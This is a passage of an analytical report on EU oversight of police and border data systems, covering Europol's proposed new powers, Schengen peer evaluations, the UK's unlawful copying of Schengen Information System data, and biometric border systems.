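Europol's powers may have changed again by then. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a new regulation that would double Europol's staff and widen its access to data, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU moves to turn Europol into an operational police force*. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU vill ge Europol ännu mer makt över våra personuppgifter*, reports that under the proposal Europol could process more data before anyone had established that the people concerned had a link to crime. National police would send it more information automatically, and it could connect to Prüm II, which EU police forces use to search one another's DNA profiles,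 fingerprints and facial images. It would also have more freedom to analyse large datasets with machine learning and to work with technology companies.

The Commission argues that investigations across borders need faster sharing and better analysis, and that simpler data protection rules would reduce administrative work. The campaign group Statewatch calls this deregulation in *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026). Both descriptions can be accurate, because a check that takes up Europol's time, such as a consultation, also gives the EDPS a chance to object. The EDPS learned of the EncroChat models through one such consultation.

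The package would also amend the police and justice cooperation rules in the data protection regulation for the EU institutions, as Lexxion's *Data Protection Insider, Issue 156* notes. That regulation established the EDPS in its present form and gives it most of its powers. The EDPS can advise Parliament and the Council on the proposal, and in 2024 it responded to 97 legislative consultations. After the November judgment, it can ask the Court to annul the adopted law only if it shows that the law directly affects its own legal position.

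## Schengen: states inspecting one another's border systems

In the Schengen area, governments inspect one another, whereas the EDPS supervises agencies of the same Union that appoints and pays it. The area's 29 countries have abolished routine checks at the borders between them, so a traveller whom Portugal admits at Lisbon Airport can go on to Poland without another routine check. Each country therefore depends on how well the others control the area's outer borders. Since 1998, officials from different countries have inspected one another's border control, visa offices, police cooperation, data protection and use of shared databases. *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/922* (2022) sets out the current procedure.

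### From visit to closure

Every year each state nominates at least one expert for each policy area, and the Commission selects a pool from them. For 2025 it accepted 525 of 545 nominees, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of the Schengen system* (2025). An inspection team has at least three national experts and at most two Commission officials. Nobody may inspect the country that employs them. EU agencies such as Frontex can send observers, who take no part in the team's decisions.

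Each country gets one full inspection in a seven-year cycle. It answers a questionnaire the year before and receives the detailed programme at least six weeks ahead. The Commission can also order unannounced inspections, normally with 24 hours' notice. Teams give no notice at internal borders, and need not give any when the Commission has solid grounds to suspect serious violations of fundamental rights. The state must give the team access to its premises and documents, including classified documents for members with security clearance.

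The team drafts its report during the visit and rates each finding as best practice, improvement necessary or non-compliant. After the state comments on the draft, the Commission adopts the report and its recommendations within four months of the visit, if a committee of member states approves. If the inspected state substantially disputes the findings, the Council decides on the recommendations instead. The state has two months to submit an action plan and reports on progress every six months until the Commission considers the plan complete.

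Stricter rules apply to a "serious deficiency", meaning a failure that could violate fundamental rights or do significant harm to other states or to the area as a whole. The state must start correcting it at once, the Council adopts the recommendations, and a team returns within a year. The Council must also approve closing the action plan.

If serious deficiencies at an external border persist and put the whole area at risk, the Council can recommend as a last resort that other states restore checks at their internal borders. It did so in May 2016, after an inspection of Greece's border with Turkey, and five countries including Germany and Austria kept checks on that basis.

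This threat has since lost much of its force, because governments can also restore checks on their own initiative. Ten Schengen states had such checks in 2025, citing migration and security, according to the European Commission's *2026 State of Schengen Report* (2026). A state with a bad inspection report has little reason to fear a measure that its neighbours take anyway. During the pandemic, the Commission also failed to scrutinise properly whether these checks complied with Schengen law, according to an EU auditors' report described in The Brussels Times' *EU audit*.

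### What the 2022 reform changed

Under the previous rules, which took effect in 2015, the Commission adopted a report on one policy area and the Council adopted the recommendations in a separate step. European Sources Online summarises complaints that this system was too rigid to adapt to new circumstances and did not seem to create enough trust among the states.

Teams now write one report per country, which normally includes the recommendations, so there are a sixth as many reports as before. Ministers are more likely to read one short report than six long ones, but inspectors now tell the state about minor findings without putting them in the report. With software, a minor finding such as a patchy log may be the first sign of a major one, as Europol's forensic network showed.

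The reform also lengthened the inspection cycle from five years to seven, set up the pool of experts so that the Commission could fill teams faster, and put more emphasis on fundamental rights. Campaign groups and ombudsmen can send evidence, which the Commission may use to plan a visit, but the report can include only information the team has verified.

### British copies of a European database

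The United Kingdom never joined the border-free area, but in February 2015 the Council let it use parts of the Schengen Information System (SIS). Police and border guards across Europe use this database to look for wanted people, missing people and stolen objects. A country enters an alert, for example to have a suspect arrested, and officers in the other countries should see it when they check that person's name. The UK's permission was provisional, and the UK had to pass an inspection before the Council would make it permanent.

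Inspectors came in June 2015 and concluded that the UK had only partly implemented the rules. A second team came in November 2017 and spent six days visiting more than twenty sites, nine of them unannounced. A leaked copy of the European Commission (2020) report on that visit shows that major faults from 2015 remained.

The worst problems concerned the Warning Index, the watchlist that British border officers used. The Home Office copied selected SIS alerts into it and mixed them with national data, which the inspectors considered unlawful. The Home Office updated the list only once a day, so an urgent alert could take up to 24 hours to reach the border. Some alerts stayed on the list after the country that issued them had deleted them. The inspectors saw the same fault in the main police computer, which still showed an alert as active a week after its deletion, so an officer could have arrested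 somebody because of it. Emergency laptops at ports and airports also held copies of the Warning Index.

Private companies ran three of the British copies of SIS, and their staff had administrator access. The inspectors asked whether American authorities could demand data from IBM and CGI, the two companies with US parents. British officials assured them that this was impossible, partly because the Home Office owned the hardware and the data. When the inspectors asked why the UK needed so many copies, the officials could not give a reason.

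The inspectors also found a fault in the automated passport gates. The search behind the gates looked for similar names as well as exact ones, so it often returned many possible matches, and the officer watching the gate saw no photographs. Some alerts require a discreet check, which the traveller must not notice. In those cases the officer could not stop the person to confirm who they were, and might report the wrong person's movements to another country. This could happen even if the gate matched every face to its passport correctly, so a certifier that tested only the face matching would have missed it.

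The UK had improved in some respects. It was blocking far fewer foreign arrest alerts than in 2015, and its office for exchanging information with other countries had better training and closer links with counter-terrorism police. But in 2016 it searched SIS 514 million times and reported only 9,542 hits on other countries' alerts, which the inspectors thought too few.

### Two years without recommendations

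The European Commission made the findings official on 16 May 2018 in its *Commission Implementing Decision establishing the report of the 2017 evaluation* (2018), but the report was classified. Nikolaj Nielsen of EUobserver revealed the copying nine days later, according to Statewatch's *UK EU Schengen data fiasco*. *Classified documents Great Britain has been massively violating Schengen rules for years* (2020) reports that he published extracts from the document in December 2019.

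Under the rules of the time, the Commission should have proposed recommendations based on the report. Instead, in June 2018, it told the member states that the deficiencies were very serious and asked them what to do. Many wanted to continue the normal procedure, according to an August note from the Council of the European Union, *Commission Implementing Decision establishing the report of the 2017 evaluation* (2018), which adds that the Commission had still proposed nothing.

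In July 2019 Julian King, the EU's British security commissioner, confirmed that the report existed. He added that there were "a number of member states that have challenges in this area", according to The Next Web's *The UK illegally copied sensitive personal data from EU databases* (2019). Statewatch's *EU Indirectly Confirms UK Is Taking “Practical Steps” After Illegal Copying* reports that he called the Commission's discussions with individual states confidential and said the UK was taking "practical steps". On 9 January 2020 members of the European Parliament pressed the Commission for an explanation but did not get one, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs still awaiting a reaction from Commission on SIS data*.

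The Commission finally proposed recommendations on 27 January 2020, four days before the UK left the EU (European Commission, *Legal provisions of COM(2020)46*, 2020). The Council of the European Union's *Draft Council Implementing Decision setting out a recommendation* (2020) contains 34 recommendations, 25 of them priorities to carry out immediately. The Council adopted the recommendations on 5 March.

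The European Commission's *Assessment of the United Kingdom's action plan to remedy the deficiencies* (27 April 2020) called the plan "not adequate". The UK had carried out six of the 34 recommendations, and only three of those were priorities. One of the other three was to give staff a shortcut for searching for industrial equipment. The UK disputed nine recommendations, including one for stronger passwords at the centre that screens passenger lists. It had tied eight, one of which it also disputed, to a new IT project that would have delayed them by at least four years. These eight included ending the unlawful copying.

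The UK lost access to SIS when the Brexit transition period ended on 31 December 2020. By then it had used the database for more than five years on a provisional permission, without passing an inspection. The AI Act's emergency rule also lets police use a system while it is still being assessed, and the British case shows how long a temporary arrangement can last once police depend on it.

That dependence probably explains much of the restraint. Cutting the UK off would have protected people's data, but other countries would have lost the thousands of hits that British officers reported on their alerts each year. There was also a reasonable case for waiting, since Brexit was likely to end the access anyway. Still, the Commission could have proposed the recommendations in 2018 without cutting the UK off. It had also begun a preliminary inquiry in 2015 that could have led to a court case, but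 it suspended the inquiry to wait for the second inspection.

### Follow-through before and after the reform

The British case took place entirely under the old rules. The table compares it with the deadlines that would apply to a serious deficiency today.

| Step | United Kingdom | Deadline now |
|---|---|---|
| End of visit to adopted report | 6 months | 4 months, or 6 weeks in urgent cases |
| Report to proposed recommendations | 20 months | 6 weeks |
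| Proposal to Council recommendations | 5 weeks | 1 month |
| First inspection to return visit | 29 months | 1 year |

The UK waited almost 28 months after the second visit for its recommendations. Today the limit would be about six and a half months. One case can't represent the whole old system, and Brexit made this one unusual. But the European Court of Auditors also found, in *EU information systems supporting border control* (2019), that weaknesses in border databases took a long time to fix, and it asked for faster correction.

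The Commission and the states sometimes miss the new deadlines. In 2025, teams inspected Bulgaria, Austria, Romania, Slovenia and Switzerland. On 18 May 2026, the Commission wrote that it would adopt the five country reports soon, but the four-month deadline for adopting them had passed by the end of April, even for an inspection that ended on 31 December. Seven states missed the deadline for their progress reports in 2024.

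Closing an action plan takes even longer. Sweden was one of the faster countries. Inspectors examined its visa work in 2024, and the Commission closed the action plan in May 2026. In Greece, inspectors found serious deficiencies in 2021 in how the authorities return people who have no right to stay, including in the safeguards for those people. A team went back in November 2024 and concluded that the deficiencies persisted. Another team had found little progress at Greece's land borders in September 2024. By April 2025, France and Hungary also had serious deficiencies outstanding. The Commission acknowledged that many deficiencies in core parts of the system had lasted for years, and that this undermined the inspections.

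The share of recommendations that states carry out is hard to calculate. The Commission's yearly Scoreboard rates progress, but the published summary averages all countries' scores in each of six policy areas, which hides the countries that are behind. The 2024 edition also left out six countries, four of them because they had just been inspected again and their reports were not ready.

Counting closed action plans would also be misleading, because a plan can be closed without proof that anyone corrected the fault. When Poland was inspected again in 2024, the Commission "technically closed" the plans still open from earlier inspections, and it planned to do the same for Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia. This makes sense because it avoids running two plans at once, and a new report can repeat an old recommendation.

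### Biometric border systems in 2025 and 2026

The largest new system is the Entry/Exit System, which records non-EU travellers and their biometric data when they cross the external border. States began using it in October 2025, and it has been fully operational since 10 April 2026. By 20 April it had registered more than 60 million entries and exits and over 30,000 refusals of entry. Nearly 800 of the people refused were considered a security threat. Daily fingerprint checks against SIS rose from about 17,000 to 87,000.

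The European Commission concluded that the system was operating efficiently. Its figures show that border guards use the system heavily, but not how often it wrongly matches a traveller or fails to recognise one. The Commission reported that some states had trouble with self-service equipment and with registering complete biometric data, and it advised them to automate more.

Inspectors mostly criticise states for using biometrics too little. The 2026 report lists 13 countries where authorities search by fingerprint inconsistently, and calls for more biometric verification to close gaps in border checks. It praises Romania, whose passport gates now send alerts automatically to the officers who carry out further checks. These concerns are sensible for officials who want to catch people travelling on false papers, but an applicant whom the software confuses with somebody else would also want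 inspectors to ask about error rates.

The quality of the stored data also limits matching software, since a fingerprint search can't find a suspect whose prints nobody entered. At the beginning of 2025, SIS held about 1.7 million alerts on people, of which 52 per cent had a photograph and 35 per cent had fingerprints. The share with fingerprints was far higher than in the UK in 2017, when 174 of the country's 31,867 alerts on people had them. Inspectors found major shortcomings in the use of the shared databases in at least half of the countries they evaluated.

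A small inspection team that visits a dozen or more sites in a week and drafts its report before going home has no time to measure an algorithm's accuracy. It can notice that an officer's screen lacks a photograph, that a deleted alert still appears, or that an airport has too few trained staff. A certifier would rarely learn these things from a provider's documents, so peer inspection could usefully supplement certification, though it could not adequately replace it.

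### Do inspectors go easy on their peers?

National experts are well suited to inspecting one another's systems because they know the work, many can obtain security clearance, and they answer to a different minister from the people they inspect. The Dutch police testers and the department that commissioned Britain's face-matching tests lacked that separation. The experts' own countries also suffer from the mistakes of the countries they inspect. The inspectors' report on the UK included complaints from several countries that, instead of arresting wanted people at its airports, the UK warned the country where they were about to land.

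Officials may soften a report on another country because that country's officials could inspect theirs within a few years. The procedure also gives governments several chances to weaken it. Team members who disagree must try to compromise, a committee of member states has to approve the text, and the Council handles the most serious or disputed cases.

The severe report on the UK is weak evidence against this worry. The UK was outside the border-free area and had voted to leave the EU more than a year before the visit, so the inspectors had little to fear from it. The findings against Greece, France and Hungary are better evidence, because all three are full members whose experts can inspect others. In December 2025 a team on an unannounced visit also found serious deficiencies in border checks at Lisbon Airport. Inspectors are evidently willing to criticise states that may later inspect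 them, although nobody outside the teams can tell which findings they left out.

Leniency seems more common after the report. The usual theory of mutual favours doesn't explain this very well, since in the British case many member states wanted to continue and the Commission delayed. A simpler explanation is that nobody has a sanction they would want to use. The states need one another's data and border guards, and the Commission needs them all to cooperate.

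Who bears the harm may matter as well. Portugal, with help from Frontex, immediately began to correct the problems at Lisbon, where weak checks could affect every other Schengen country. In Greece, where the people at risk included foreigners facing deportation, the deficiencies lasted at least three years. The two problems differ in difficulty, so the contrast is only weak evidence that peers press harder for security than for the rights of people who can't vote in any of their countries.

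Unannounced visits would be a good way to test for leniency. If inspectors regularly found much worse conditions on them than on announced visits to similar places, that would suggest states were tidying up beforehand or inspection teams were being polite. Frontex must recommend at least 30 places for unannounced visits every year. The Commission carried out one unannounced evaluation in 2024, of three consulates in Mumbai, where it found no serious deficiencies, and one in 2025, at Lisbon.
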